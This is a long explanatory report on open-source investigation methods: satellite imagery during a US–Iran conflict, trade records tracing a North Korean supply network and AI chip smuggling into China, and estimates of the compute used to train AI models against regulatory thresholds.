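The security case for some delay is strong. Iran was killing American soldiers in the Gulf at the time, and Planet's customers normally get pictures within hours. A fresh image of an air base shows where the aircraft are parked and where the defenders have moved their radar. After an attack, it also shows which missiles hit, so the attacker can aim again at what is still standing.

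There is no public evidence that Iran used images from an American company. That absence is a weak argument against the restrictions, because a purchase through a middleman would leave little public trace. Specialists also told Reuters that Iran might be getting commercial images through other adversaries of the United States.

A better argument is that Iran had other suppliers. Several news outlets reported that it received targeting data from Russia and images from China. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images to Iran. The *Financial Times* found that one of them had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024. Another, MizarVision, had published detailed pictures of American military activity. Evan Hill of the *Washington Post*, who studied images that Iran released, concluded that the Iranians had "actually quite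 good targeting of their own". American restrictions could not cut Iran off from satellite images, but they could still leave it with fewer images and longer gaps between them.

Sam Lair, a researcher at the Martin Center, accepts the need to keep images from an enemy who wants to use them for targeting. But he told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem" and that he wasn't sure an indefinite hold did.

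He is right about anything that moves. A warship at 20 knots travels nearly 900 kilometres in a day, so even the EU's delay makes a picture almost useless for finding it again. Pictures of aircraft and mobile air defences stay useful to an attacker for longer, but usually for less than two weeks. A delay protects buildings less because they do not move, but so does an indefinite hold, because the attacker can find the same buildings in pictures from before the war. The longer hold mainly helps by keeping an enemy from learning whether a damaged radar is still out of action after two weeks. That has some value, but probably not enough to justify closing the image record of a whole region.

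Lair suspects that the real motive was embarrassment over what the images had shown, such as the school and the dead service members. Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar, Vantor's predecessor, thinks much the same. The timing fits, since the restrictions followed within days of the most awkward stories, but news coverage of Iranian attacks was also heaviest then. The areas covered are better evidence of the motive. Abdel-Ghani notes that the limits reach areas where American forces are not officially stationed, and protecting American soldiers does not obviously require hiding Gaza, though protecting Israeli soldiers might. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asked about the Minab strike, said that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen".

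Even a two-week wait for images is long for a reporter. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, says that independent checking matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still dispute what happened. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, says that without prompt images his team has to qualify its findings more heavily.

Analysts of weapons programmes lose much less from a short delay. Digging a tunnel or a field of silos takes months, so an analyst who learns of it two weeks late still learns of it early. An indefinite hold does more harm because analysts cannot tell whether the pictures will ever be released, and in the meantime they cannot use them to check a government's claims about the state of a bombed enrichment plant. Most of the history is recoverable if Planet later releases the whole archive, but if it releases only selected pictures, outsiders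 will not know what is missing.

### What analysts used instead

European companies were the closest replacement. Airbus sells high-resolution images for a few hundred dollars each, and SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* reported new business from energy traders, insurers, shipping firms and news organisations. Other analysts bought from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. These images can be as sharp as American ones, but buying them individually is a poor substitute for a daily feed, because the buyer has to know which place to look at and on which day, and a hundred images cost tens of thousands of dollars. Airbus would not tell CJR its policy on the region, so analysts could not count on the supply either.

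The free Sentinel-2 images cover everything, but with ten-metre pixels. Reuters used Sentinel images to identify a suspected oil slick covering dozens of square kilometres near Iran's Kharg Island, and the *New York Times* used them to show Israel's destruction of towns in southern Lebanon. But the images are too coarse to show a vehicle at a tunnel entrance, or which of two neighbouring sheds a missile hit.

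Radar gets around smoke and cloud. On 7 April Bellingcat released a free map of probable war damage in Iran and the Gulf, made from Sentinel-1 data. MiGFlug's *When Satellites Go Dark* names the method as a pixel-wise t-test. The strength of the echo from each patch of ground varies a little from pass to pass in any case, because of rain, crops or parked lorries. For each pixel, the test therefore asks whether the change after a certain date is large compared with that ordinary variation. In a simple form,

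t = (average after − average before) ÷ (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where s is the usual variation between passes, and n₁ and n₂ are the number of passes before and after.

In an invented example, a satellite passes over a site 20 times before an attack and 5 times after it. A building's echo normally varies by 1 decibel but changes by 3 after the attack. Dividing that change by 1 × √(1/20 + 1/5), or 0.5, gives a t of 6, which chance would almost never produce. A ploughed field's echo also changes by 3 decibels, but it normally varies by 4, so its t is only 1.5 and the change may mean nothing.

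A high score on the radar map shows that something changed, but not what. Bombing and demolition can look the same, and analysts can't use the map to identify the weapon or the building's purpose. The map also needs several satellite passes after the event to become reliable, and damage to an underground hall may not alter the surface at all. Radar is most useful for deciding where to buy a sharp image.

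An unusual substitute came from Iran, whose government released satellite images of more than a hundred successful strikes on sites used by American forces and their partners. Hill and his colleagues at the *Washington Post* laid these over the latest high-resolution Planet images they could get, to see whether buildings, roads and fences matched. They then looked for the same damage in recent, lower-resolution European images. The Iranian images passed these checks. The reporters also searched older Planet images and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran had not shown. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged.

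This is impressive work, but both parts of the check have gaps. An old picture can prove that an image shows the right base, but not that the crater in it is real. The European image can confirm a burnt-out hangar, but is too coarse to confirm a small hole in a roof. Iran also had a strong incentive to publish its hits and leave out its misses, so the pictures can't be used to judge how accurate its missiles were. CJR points out that with more recent Planet images the reporters could have been more precise, and fully confident that the Iranian images were genuine. The American restrictions had made an enemy government an important source on damage to American bases.

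### Common Space

Greer has helped found Common Space, a nonprofit that wants to launch its own satellite for humanitarian groups and journalists. It would take no money that tied it to the US or any other government. According to CJR, the nonprofit still has to find a country outside American control to operate from, devise safeguards so that armies can't use the satellite for targeting, and raise the money to build and launch it.

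The safeguards may be the hardest part. Images that show aid workers where a shell landed give the gunner the same information, and if Common Space delays its images to address this, it will face the same argument about how long the delay should be. Leaving the United States would not end political pressure. The EU agreed to Washington's request over the Gulf of Oman, and Ukraine announced in 2024 that it had persuaded satellite companies to limit pictures of its territory. A single satellite also could not photograph most of the world's land every day, as Planet does with more than 200. It could take an independent picture of a place that someone already suspected, which is roughly what Airbus sells now.

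Governments could instead give away more images, as the United States does with Landsat. But the Trump administration has cut funding for the next Landsat mission and told NASA to study whether companies could take it over.

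## Trade records: a North Korean supply network and smuggled AI chips

By September 2015, Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, a Chinese company, had sent North Korea two shipments of aluminium oxide worth a total of $253,219. The powder has many ordinary uses, but it can also help uranium-enrichment centrifuges resist corrosion. Satellites could not have identified the cargo, but C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that traces smuggling, found the shipments in customs records and reported them with the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, in *In China's Shadow* (2016).

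Washington can't ask a satellite company to withhold records like these, but traders fill in the forms themselves and other governments decide who may read them. Researchers now combine similar records with court papers and press reports to estimate how many advanced AI chips reach China despite American export controls.

### What the paperwork contains

In a customs declaration, a trader tells the authorities a shipment's contents, weight, value and destination. A bill of lading is the carrier's receipt for a cargo and normally names the sender, the recipient and the ports. Some countries release such records, and companies like Panjiva collect them and sell access. Company registers list directors, shareholders and addresses.

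Analysts can also trace individual ships. Most large ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts their identity and position. Each hull also has a number that stays the same when the ship changes name, owner or flag. An analyst can therefore tell that the *Victory 3* used to be the *MV Light*, which an American destroyer intercepted in 2011 on suspicion of carrying missile parts to Myanmar.

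None of these records proves much alone, so analysts link them through people who appear in more than one. C4ADS drew on the work of a United Nations panel on North Korea, which had observed that smugglers replace shell companies quickly but the people who run them often stay for years.

### From 39 ships to one trading house

C4ADS started with 39 ships that the UN panel or the news site NK News had linked to North Korea. It used Equasis, a maritime database, to find the companies that owned and managed each ship, and corporate registers to find those companies' directors and shareholders. It then searched for other companies the same people ran, and for ships those companies owned. The resulting network had 147 ships, 167 people and 248 companies.

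One of the original ships, the *Pole Star*, belonged to "Hong Xiang 66 (HK) Shipping Ltd". The Hong Kong register had no company of exactly that name, but it had a Hong Xiang 66 (Hong Kong) Shipping Ltd, whose sole owner was a Chinese businesswoman, Ma Xiaohong. She chaired the Liaoning Hongxiang Group, which advertised its trade with North Korea on its website. Dandong Hongxiang was the group's largest company by registered capital.

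The links in such a network vary greatly in strength. In March 2014 the group's vice chairman, Zhou Jianshu, transferred his share in a Hong Kong company to Ma. That is good evidence of a real connection, because both had to take part. A shared address is much weaker evidence, because many companies gave the address of their company secretary, a firm that files paperwork for clients, and two clients of the same secretary may never have heard of each other. Six of these firms represented 82 of the 160 Hong Kong companies in the network.

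### $532 million of trade

Panjiva's records showed that between January 2011 and September 2015 Dandong Hongxiang imported $360.5 million of goods from North Korea and exported $171.0 million of goods there. C4ADS said the total, $532 million, was by one estimate almost enough to pay for North Korea's enrichment plants and to design, make and test its nuclear weapons.

That comparison is misleading because only the imports earned North Korea money, and it had to pay for the exports. The difference was about $190 million over nearly five years, before subtracting what North Korea spent producing the goods it sold. Much of the trade was also legal at the time. C4ADS said that it was making no judgement about where the money went, but readers are likely to remember the comparison with bombs.

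The total may also be too low. In a company presentation that the FBI later obtained, Dandong Hongxiang claimed trade of $250 million in 2010, more than a fifth of all commerce between China and North Korea. Its trade in the customs records averages about $112 million a year for the period that followed. The company may have exaggerated, or it may have bought goods abroad through other firms, so the goods did not appear under its name in Chinese customs data.

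The evidence on weapons materials was thin. C4ADS found company adverts for at least four products with possible military or nuclear uses: pure aluminium ingots, aluminium oxide and two tungsten compounds. The adverts don't show that the company sold any of these to North Korea. Customs records confirmed that it exported aluminium oxide there, which made up about 0.15% of its exports to the country, but C4ADS said it could not identify the final user.

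### The complaint under seal

C4ADS published its findings on 19 September 2016. A week later the US government announced criminal charges against Dandong Hongxiang, Ma, Zhou and two other executives. One Free Korea's *Treasury sanctions, DOJ indicts Chinese for violating N. Korea sanctions* (2016) credited C4ADS with being the first to implicate them. The blogger who wrote it had advised C4ADS on its research.

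It was the first to do so in public, but investigators had already built a case. An FBI agent had sworn the complaint, *United States of America v. Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development Co. Ltd* (2016), under seal on 3 August. By then agents had used search warrants to obtain emails and bank statements. In late June, someone from law enforcement had also visited a Hong Kong address shared by 11 of the company's alleged front companies and found an unrelated business occupying the room. C4ADS may have passed on tips before it published, since it had begun work the previous autumn, but as a private group it could not search anyone's email.

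The charges were more about money than materials. In August 2009 the US Treasury had sanctioned the North Korean bank Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation, cutting it off from the dollar system. According to the complaint, Dandong Hongxiang then used at least 22 front companies to buy goods in dollars for the bank's customers, and the bank settled with it through an account in Pyongyang. In one deal Dandong Hongxiang paid $320 a tonne for fertiliser and charged the North Korean buyer $405. The agent took the 21% margin as a sign that the company was charging extra for the legal risk.

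One Free Korea conceded that the government had acted on almost none of the conduct in the C4ADS report. However, C4ADS had used the Hong Kong register to identify Fanwell and Win Trade as companies that Zhou owned, and the FBI named both as front companies. Two companies out of 22 is a small overlap, but C4ADS found them without a warrant, which suggests that registry searches can identify real front companies.

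The Treasury imposed sanctions on the company and the four executives on the day the charges became public. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and China-Based Company Charged with Using Front Companies* also announced a civil action to seize the money in 25 Chinese bank accounts. A grand jury did not indict the defendants until July 2019, according to the department's *Four Chinese Nationals and Chinese Company Indicted for Conspiracy*, although many reports called the earlier complaint an indictment. Both documents contain allegations, which the government would still have to prove at trial.

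In *Risky Business*, C4ADS has since presented its report as proof that open-source research can help bring sanctions violators to justice. The timing supports only a weaker claim. American officials had already gone to Beijing about the company, and Chinese police opened their own investigation that September, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Says Chinese Executive Helped North Korea Dodge Sanctions*. Washington also had other reasons to act when it did, since North Korea had just tested its fifth nuclear device (Toh, 2016). The report did give journalists something to cite besides the government's allegations, and the *Times* mentioned the aluminium oxide.

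Prosecutors stayed silent for an ordinary reason, since a suspect who hears about a case can move her money. The later effect on North Korea's trade is hard to see. *Chinese Border City Enables Sanctions Evasion, Report Claims* (Ridgwell, 2020) reports that Britain's Royal United Services Institute found in 2020 that firms in Dandong were still buying North Korean coal and sending back goods that might serve the country's weapons programmes.

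### Estimating the trade in smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Customs records don't identify chips as smuggled. They may show a server's legal shipment to a buyer in, say, Malaysia, but not what happens to it afterwards. Researchers have therefore counted both chips that went missing outside China and chips on sale inside it.

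The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) began with the sellers. In October 2023, its best guess was that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. By June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist were arguing in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smuggling was large enough to undermine the controls significantly. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

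The core of the estimate is one multiplication:

chips smuggled = number of sellers × chips per seller

The *Wall Street Journal* had reported more than 70 distributors in China in 2024, and the *New York Times* nearly 100 stores. One seller told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which reuses much of the CNAS model, gives ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller a year.

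Multiplying the geometric midpoints of those ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, gives 118,000 chips. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. The published range is narrower because the model draws values at random many times, and the extremes seldom coincide. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from sales per seller, where the top of the range is 59 times the bottom. The evidence for that number is mostly what sellers told reporters, and black-market sellers have reasons to overstate their sales as well as to hide them.

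In April 2026, Epoch AI published its own estimate of the computing capacity of AI chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025. Because newer chips are more powerful, the estimate is in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median is 660,000, about a third of all AI computing capacity in China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers rent over the internet, a practice American rules generally allow.

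Epoch AI listed twelve alleged cases of AI chip smuggling, involving a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of the cases account for almost nine-tenths of that number.

The larger rests on an indictment of employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of sending servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that passed them on to China. The prosecutors specifically allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, though they also allege that most of the front company's servers went there.

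The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 is the difference. IAEA inspectors make a similar comparison between a plant's records and the uranium they can measure. In both cases, a gap doesn't show where the missing items went. The missing chips could be in a warehouse or with a lawful buyer, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none reached China.

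The best-established case on the list is a small one, in which a plea deal accounts for 1,776 H100s.

### If investigators catch one chip in four

Epoch AI first lowers the alleged total to allow for accusations that may be false or exaggerated. It then has to guess what share of all smuggling the known cases represent. Its central guess is 25%, based partly on how often the authorities detect tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

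Its median from this side is 530,000 H100-equivalents. At a detection rate of 25%, that implies about 130,000 in known cases after the discounts. Holding those 130,000 fixed and changing only the detection rate gives these totals:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 217,000 |
| 80% | 163,000 |

Epoch AI's article puts the top of its detection-rate range at 80% in the main text and 60% in a footnote. That discrepancy alone changes its estimate by more than 50,000 H100s.

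Tax evasion is a poor guide to the share of smuggled chips that is detected. Someone who hides a little income may never attract attention, but a front company that orders billions of dollars' worth of servers probably will, and once investigators catch it they can trace its earlier orders. If a few big operations smuggle most of the chips, the share detected could be well above 25% and the total smaller. On the other hand, prosecutors may have cases they have not announced. Epoch AI acknowledges that it cannot choose a figure confidently from the evidence.

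A second estimate, from the sellers' side, has a median of 700,000. The two medians are fairly close, but the estimates are not independent, because several cases appear on both lists and chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale in China in 2025 may include some of the Supermicro servers. Epoch AI gives more weight to the lower estimate, but its combined median of 660,000 is closer to the higher one. It explains that averaging two lopsided distributions pushes the median up.

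Another estimate, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. It started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used the CNAS model of the market, so the three estimates agree partly because they share a source. This is the echo chamber problem that the Nuclear Notebook team warned about. The estimates differ mainly over which chips smugglers carried. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 280,000 chips and ChinaTalk 216,000. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents, at 480,000 against 312,000, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips.

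All three medians imply that smuggling is a serious gap in the controls, but they don't show whether it is China's main source of AI computing. If the top of Epoch AI's range is right, smuggled chips would account for most of China's capacity. Near the bottom of the range, smuggling would be a secondary source, and prosecutors or reporters would already have found most of it.

### Nvidia changes its answer

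By May 2025, American newspapers had been interviewing sellers of banned chips in China for almost a year. That month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*.

In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that chips were being smuggled. Lawmakers who questioned him in private on 1 December gave slightly different accounts. The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) reported that he had admitted it of Nvidia's own chips, while one congressman told NPR that Huang had spoken only of American chips, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Two days later he told a Senate committee in public, "Regretfully,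 I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it." Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* adds that he placed the leak far down the supply chain, with "our customer's customer's customer".

The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported that Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. But he said Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after inspections of some shipments were blocked. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

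Huang's admission establishes that smuggling happens, but not on what scale. In the Supermicro case, the government again knew before the public did. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment revealed the allegations, so anyone who estimated the total in the meantime missed the largest known case.

### How trade records mislead

Customs forms record what traders say they are shipping, which can be false. In 2013 Panama stopped a North Korean ship, the *Chong Chon Gang*, and found 25 containers of military equipment, including two MiG-21 fighters, under a cargo of sugar. Smugglers also mislabel their private papers. The FBI complaint describes bank statements attached to emails under names such as "passport details".

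Transshipment means unloading goods in one country and sending them on to another. It splits one journey into two sets of records, so an exporter can truthfully declare a sale to Hong Kong even if the goods then go elsewhere. The CFHK Foundation (2025), which campaigns on Hong Kong, used data from C4ADS and company records to argue that the territory has become a hub for sending restricted goods to sanctioned countries. But much lawful trade also passes through Hong Kong, so the route itself is not evidence of smuggling.

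Inspectors can be deceived too. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites reporting that smugglers have passed off other servers as the ones they had already sent to China. If that reporting is right, even a full count of the chips at a company's sites would not prove that none had left.

People with the same name cause false matches. C4ADS found a ceramics company in Shenyang whose owner's name was written in the same Chinese characters as Ma Xiaohong's, but said it needed more research to establish whether she was the same person. In its copy of the 2014 share transfer, the middle character of Ma's name is different, probably because of a clerical error, since the address is in Dandong. Such errors can easily make a search miss a true match or produce a false one. The FBI could use Ma's identity-card number to identify her.

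Countries with open records also look worse than those without them. Hong Kong accounted for 160 of the 248 companies in the North Korean network, and C4ADS warned that this was because it could get far more data there than anywhere else. Mainland China is harder to study, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025) calls its customs and legal regime "opaque". This helps smugglers and any government that doesn't want outsiders to monitor it. Ships can also disappear from tracking data. Many in the Hongxiang fleet had long gaps in their AIS signals, though these can result from a broken transponder as well as one the captain has switched off.

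### When the firm is innocent

A bank may close a company's account after seeing its name in a report on North Korean smuggling, without waiting for a trial. Depositors can also react quickly to an accusation. In 2005, the United States accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macao, of laundering money, and depositors withdrew 34% of its deposits within six days. A private report carries less weight than an accusation by the US Treasury, but the company it names also has fewer ways to respond.

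Even a formal charge can fail to produce a conviction. The law firm Willkie (2026) describes the case of a trader accused of helping North Korea sell tobacco through front companies. In April 2026 a jury acquitted him of conspiracy to commit bank fraud, and the judge declared a mistrial on five other charges. The prosecutors had emails, witnesses and years of preparation, which researchers working from a company register do not have.

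C4ADS took several precautions. It preferred official documents, offered readers copies of the Hong Kong filings on request, and stated that naming a company did not imply that it had broken any law. It reported that Dandong Hongxiang had sent 164 shipments, mostly of glass, to at least 15 American companies, but did not name those companies in its account.

These precautions help, but a disclaimer at the front of a report does little to protect someone named 40 pages later. C4ADS named a shipping agency's contact person and noted that a part-owner of the company that managed the *MV Light* had the same name, but said it had not verified any connection. It would have lost very little by leaving the name out until it had a matching date of birth or address.

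Chip researchers have the same problem. Epoch AI labels its largest case "Supermicro", although the charges it describes are against employees. Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, accounts for about two-fifths of the alleged smuggling total. If Megaspeed turns out to be innocent, Epoch AI will have wronged the company and will need to lower the estimate.

Commercial firms now do much of this work. C4ADS relied on three, Panjiva, Windward and Palantir, for data and software, so a reader repeating the whole study may have to pay for subscriptions. Kharon, a company that investigates sanctions risks, was covering the Dandong network by 2019. In 2026 Tesari, a private intelligence firm, found documents on the Nvidia chips behind a Chinese satellite company's image-analysis software, according to Business Today. The satellite company had described the 16 chips in a scientific paper the year before.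 They were A800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the American export limits of the time, so their presence in China was not evidence of smuggling.

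## Estimating how much computing power trained an AI model

A count of a company's chips sets an upper limit on its computing, but doesn't show how much went into any one model. Epoch AI has published estimates of that amount, called training compute, for more than a thousand models. Satellite images can't show a training run, so the estimates depend on technical disclosures, and the companies with the largest models now disclose very little.

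### What the database holds

Epoch AI built its public database for a report on the history of AI computing, and still adds models by hand and through a weekly automated web search. The database contained 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, according to the documentation page *Inclusion*, and 3,731 by late November, according to Epoch AI's *Records*.

Epoch includes a model only if it learns from data, someone has actually trained it, and reliable documents show that it exists. It therefore includes a 1950s learning machine that has no scientific paper of its own, but leaves out a purely theoretical study of such machines. Epoch marks about 30% of the models as notable, for example because they advanced the state of the art, cost more than $1 million to train or had over a million monthly users.

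Epoch's database lists a parameter count for 64% of its models (parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). It lists training compute for 1,429 models, or 38%, and the number of chips for 860. It lists utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieved, for only 63.

Each entry also has a confidence label, set by its least certain number. "Confident" means Epoch thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of its figure. The factor is 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative".

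Anyone can download the data for free, and many entries include notes explaining the reasoning. The note for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model, gives two estimates of its training compute, 7.7 × 10²³ and 8.4 × 10²³ operations, each calculated in a different way. Readers can repeat both calculations and dispute any of the inputs.

The documentation defines some terms inconsistently. *Inclusion* requires 5,000 citations for a model to count as "highly cited", whereas Epoch AI's *AI Models* requires 1,000. The pages also differ on whether a "frontier" model is one of the top five or the top ten by compute at its release, so two people following Epoch's rules could count different numbers of frontier models.

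Epoch AI's *Changelog* records corrections to the method, such as a new formula in 2025 for the electricity that older data centres used, but it does not list revised estimates for particular models. Someone who wants to know whether Epoch has changed its figure for a model may have to compare saved copies of the file. By contrast, Lewis and Eveleth announced their mistake about when work started at Yumen.

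### Two formulas

The first method counts the arithmetic. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the parameters, and this takes about twice as long, so it adds four more:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

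If the developer trains on the data twice, every token counts twice. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count. If that fraction is an eighth, an analyst who doesn't know this and uses the model's total size will get an estimate eight times too high.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

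Chips fall well short of their peak speed because they wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30% to 50%. Epoch prefers the first formula when it has the inputs, because the second usually requires guessing the utilisation.

### Llama 3.1 405B, worked both ways

Meta published the inputs for both formulas when it released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Its paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

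6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵

The estimate is 38 followed by 24 zeros. Meta's paper reports the same total, but Meta probably used the same formula, so the match is only weak evidence that the estimate is right.

For the second method, the model card that covers the whole family, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. That is equivalent to 16,384 chips, about the most Meta used at once, running for 78 days. NVIDIA puts the chip's peak speed at 989 trillion operations a second for the 16-bit numbers Meta used. Meta measured its utilisation at 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training, so 40% is a fair middle value:

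30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10²⁵

The second answer is 16% higher than the first. Errors on either side could explain all of the difference.

The first formula leaves out most of the work of comparing each token with the others in the same passage. Nvidia's fuller count of operations per token for this model, with passages of 8,192 tokens, is 9% higher, which raises the total to 4.1 × 10²⁵. Meta also trained the model on about 800 billion tokens in longer passages of up to 128,000 tokens, where the comparisons take far more work. If those tokens came on top of the 15.6 trillion, as the paper's description suggests, the total rises to between 4.3 and 4.6 × 10²⁵.

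However, the hardware figure may be too high. The training run stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty equipment, and Meta says only that the chips spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. If the 30.84 million hours include the idle time, the total could be as low as 4.0 × 10²⁵. If utilisation was also 38% instead of 40%, the total drops to 3.8 × 10²⁵, the same as the first method's initial figure.

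Meta's figures don't show which explanation is right. The hardware method gave the lower answer for Llama 2, so it doesn't always overestimate. A gap of 16% is also much smaller than the factor of 3 that Epoch allows for even its best estimates.

### When the company publishes neither

In 2020 OpenAI reported that training its largest ImageGPT model, an image generator, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single chip, and it named the chip. Epoch had to assume only the utilisation and the number format to estimate that the training took 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Three years later OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch based its GPT-4 estimate on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run, and labels it "Speculative".

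*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI companies on their openness, found that training compute and training data were among the topics they disclosed least about. It attributed the differences between companies mainly to how much each one cared about transparency, and less to outside pressure. Publishing total training compute gives a company's rivals a hint about its costs, but it reveals much less than publishing details of its data or design would.

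Disclosure has not obviously declined across the field. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable new base models in 2023, of which 44 had a known compute figure. Since 2010, the number with a known figure has grown by 18% a year, compared with 12% for all notable models. But the known figures include Epoch's own estimates, and many of the models counted are well below the frontier. The evidence for a decline comes from leading companies such as OpenAI, whose models matter most to the public and to regulators.

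Training compute is harder to estimate when a company discloses nothing. Suppose the only evidence is press reports suggesting that a company trained a model for two to six months on 20,000 to 80,000 H100s. The analyst doesn't know whether the company used 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and the chip's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
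| Chips | 20,000 | 80,000 | 4 |
| Days | 60 | 180 | 3 |
| Peak speed, in trillions of operations a second | 989 | 1,979 | 2 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 40 |

The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent, the analyst can square the logarithms of the four ratios, add them and take the square root of the sum. This gives a range from roughly 7 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶, a factor of about 7. But that assumes the press reports are right. If the company used a different chip, or ran two training jobs on the same machines, the true figure could be well outside the range.

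Utilisation can also fall outside Epoch's typical range. In a short benchmark on 2,304 chips, Nvidia trained a copy of Llama 3.1 405B using 16-bit numbers at 54% utilisation, which is above that range and well above what Meta achieved with the same kind of chip.

Epoch has a third method for models it knows almost nothing about. It takes models with known compute, plots their scores on a test such as a mathematics exam against that compute, and fits a curve. It then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the unknown model's score, and repeats this for many tests. The method overestimates compute when a company has learned to get the same scores with less of it. Epoch says researchers must leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects test scores, because the argument would be circular.

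### The largest known runs

Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch estimated took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its successor, Grok 4, had the largest training run for which Epoch has given a figure in its public overview, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly 13 times Meta's total for Llama 3.1 405B.

In September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI's overview still listed it as the largest known training run. According to the same overview, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the record should have passed 2 × 10²⁷ by then. Perhaps the largest runs stopped growing so fast, or perhaps companies made larger runs that outsiders couldn't identify. Epoch may also have newer figures elsewhere, because the overview is partly out of date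 and still gives the size of its database as just over 3,200 models.

Public compute figures for the closed frontier models of 2026 are few and unreliable. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for "probably Mythos 5", an Anthropic model, and "possibly GPT-5.5 as well". This is one writer's informal guess, and he is unsure which model it describes. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on Epoch's index of AI capabilities in September 2026, but Epoch's overview that month had no compute figure for the model. OpenAI sold access to Astra, which let outsiders test its capabilities but not measure how much computing had been used to train it.

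### The numbers in law

The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", and places extra duties on their makers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports to the government above a threshold of 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same threshold that year in SB 53, its frontier AI law.

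Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two thresholds by either method, so the difference between the two estimates has no legal effect. The invented company's model is harder to place. Every estimate in the table is above the European threshold, but the narrower range runs from below the American threshold to well above it. Placing a model is harder still with a Speculative label, because the central estimate would have to exceed about 3 × 10²⁶ for the bottom of the range to be above even the European threshold.

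There is little evidence that Epoch's data determined either number. Epoch says that the British government and Stanford's AI Index cite its research, but citations don't show that the research set a threshold. The clearest connection is from regulation to Epoch, which describes 10²³, its line for a "large-scale" model, as a threshold that some regulatory frameworks already use.

Epoch's data are more useful for judging how many models the thresholds will cover. In May 2025 it projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A rule written for a handful of companies would then cover a whole industry unless lawmakers raised the threshold. The projection covers only announced models, so it excludes any that a company trains and keeps for its own use.

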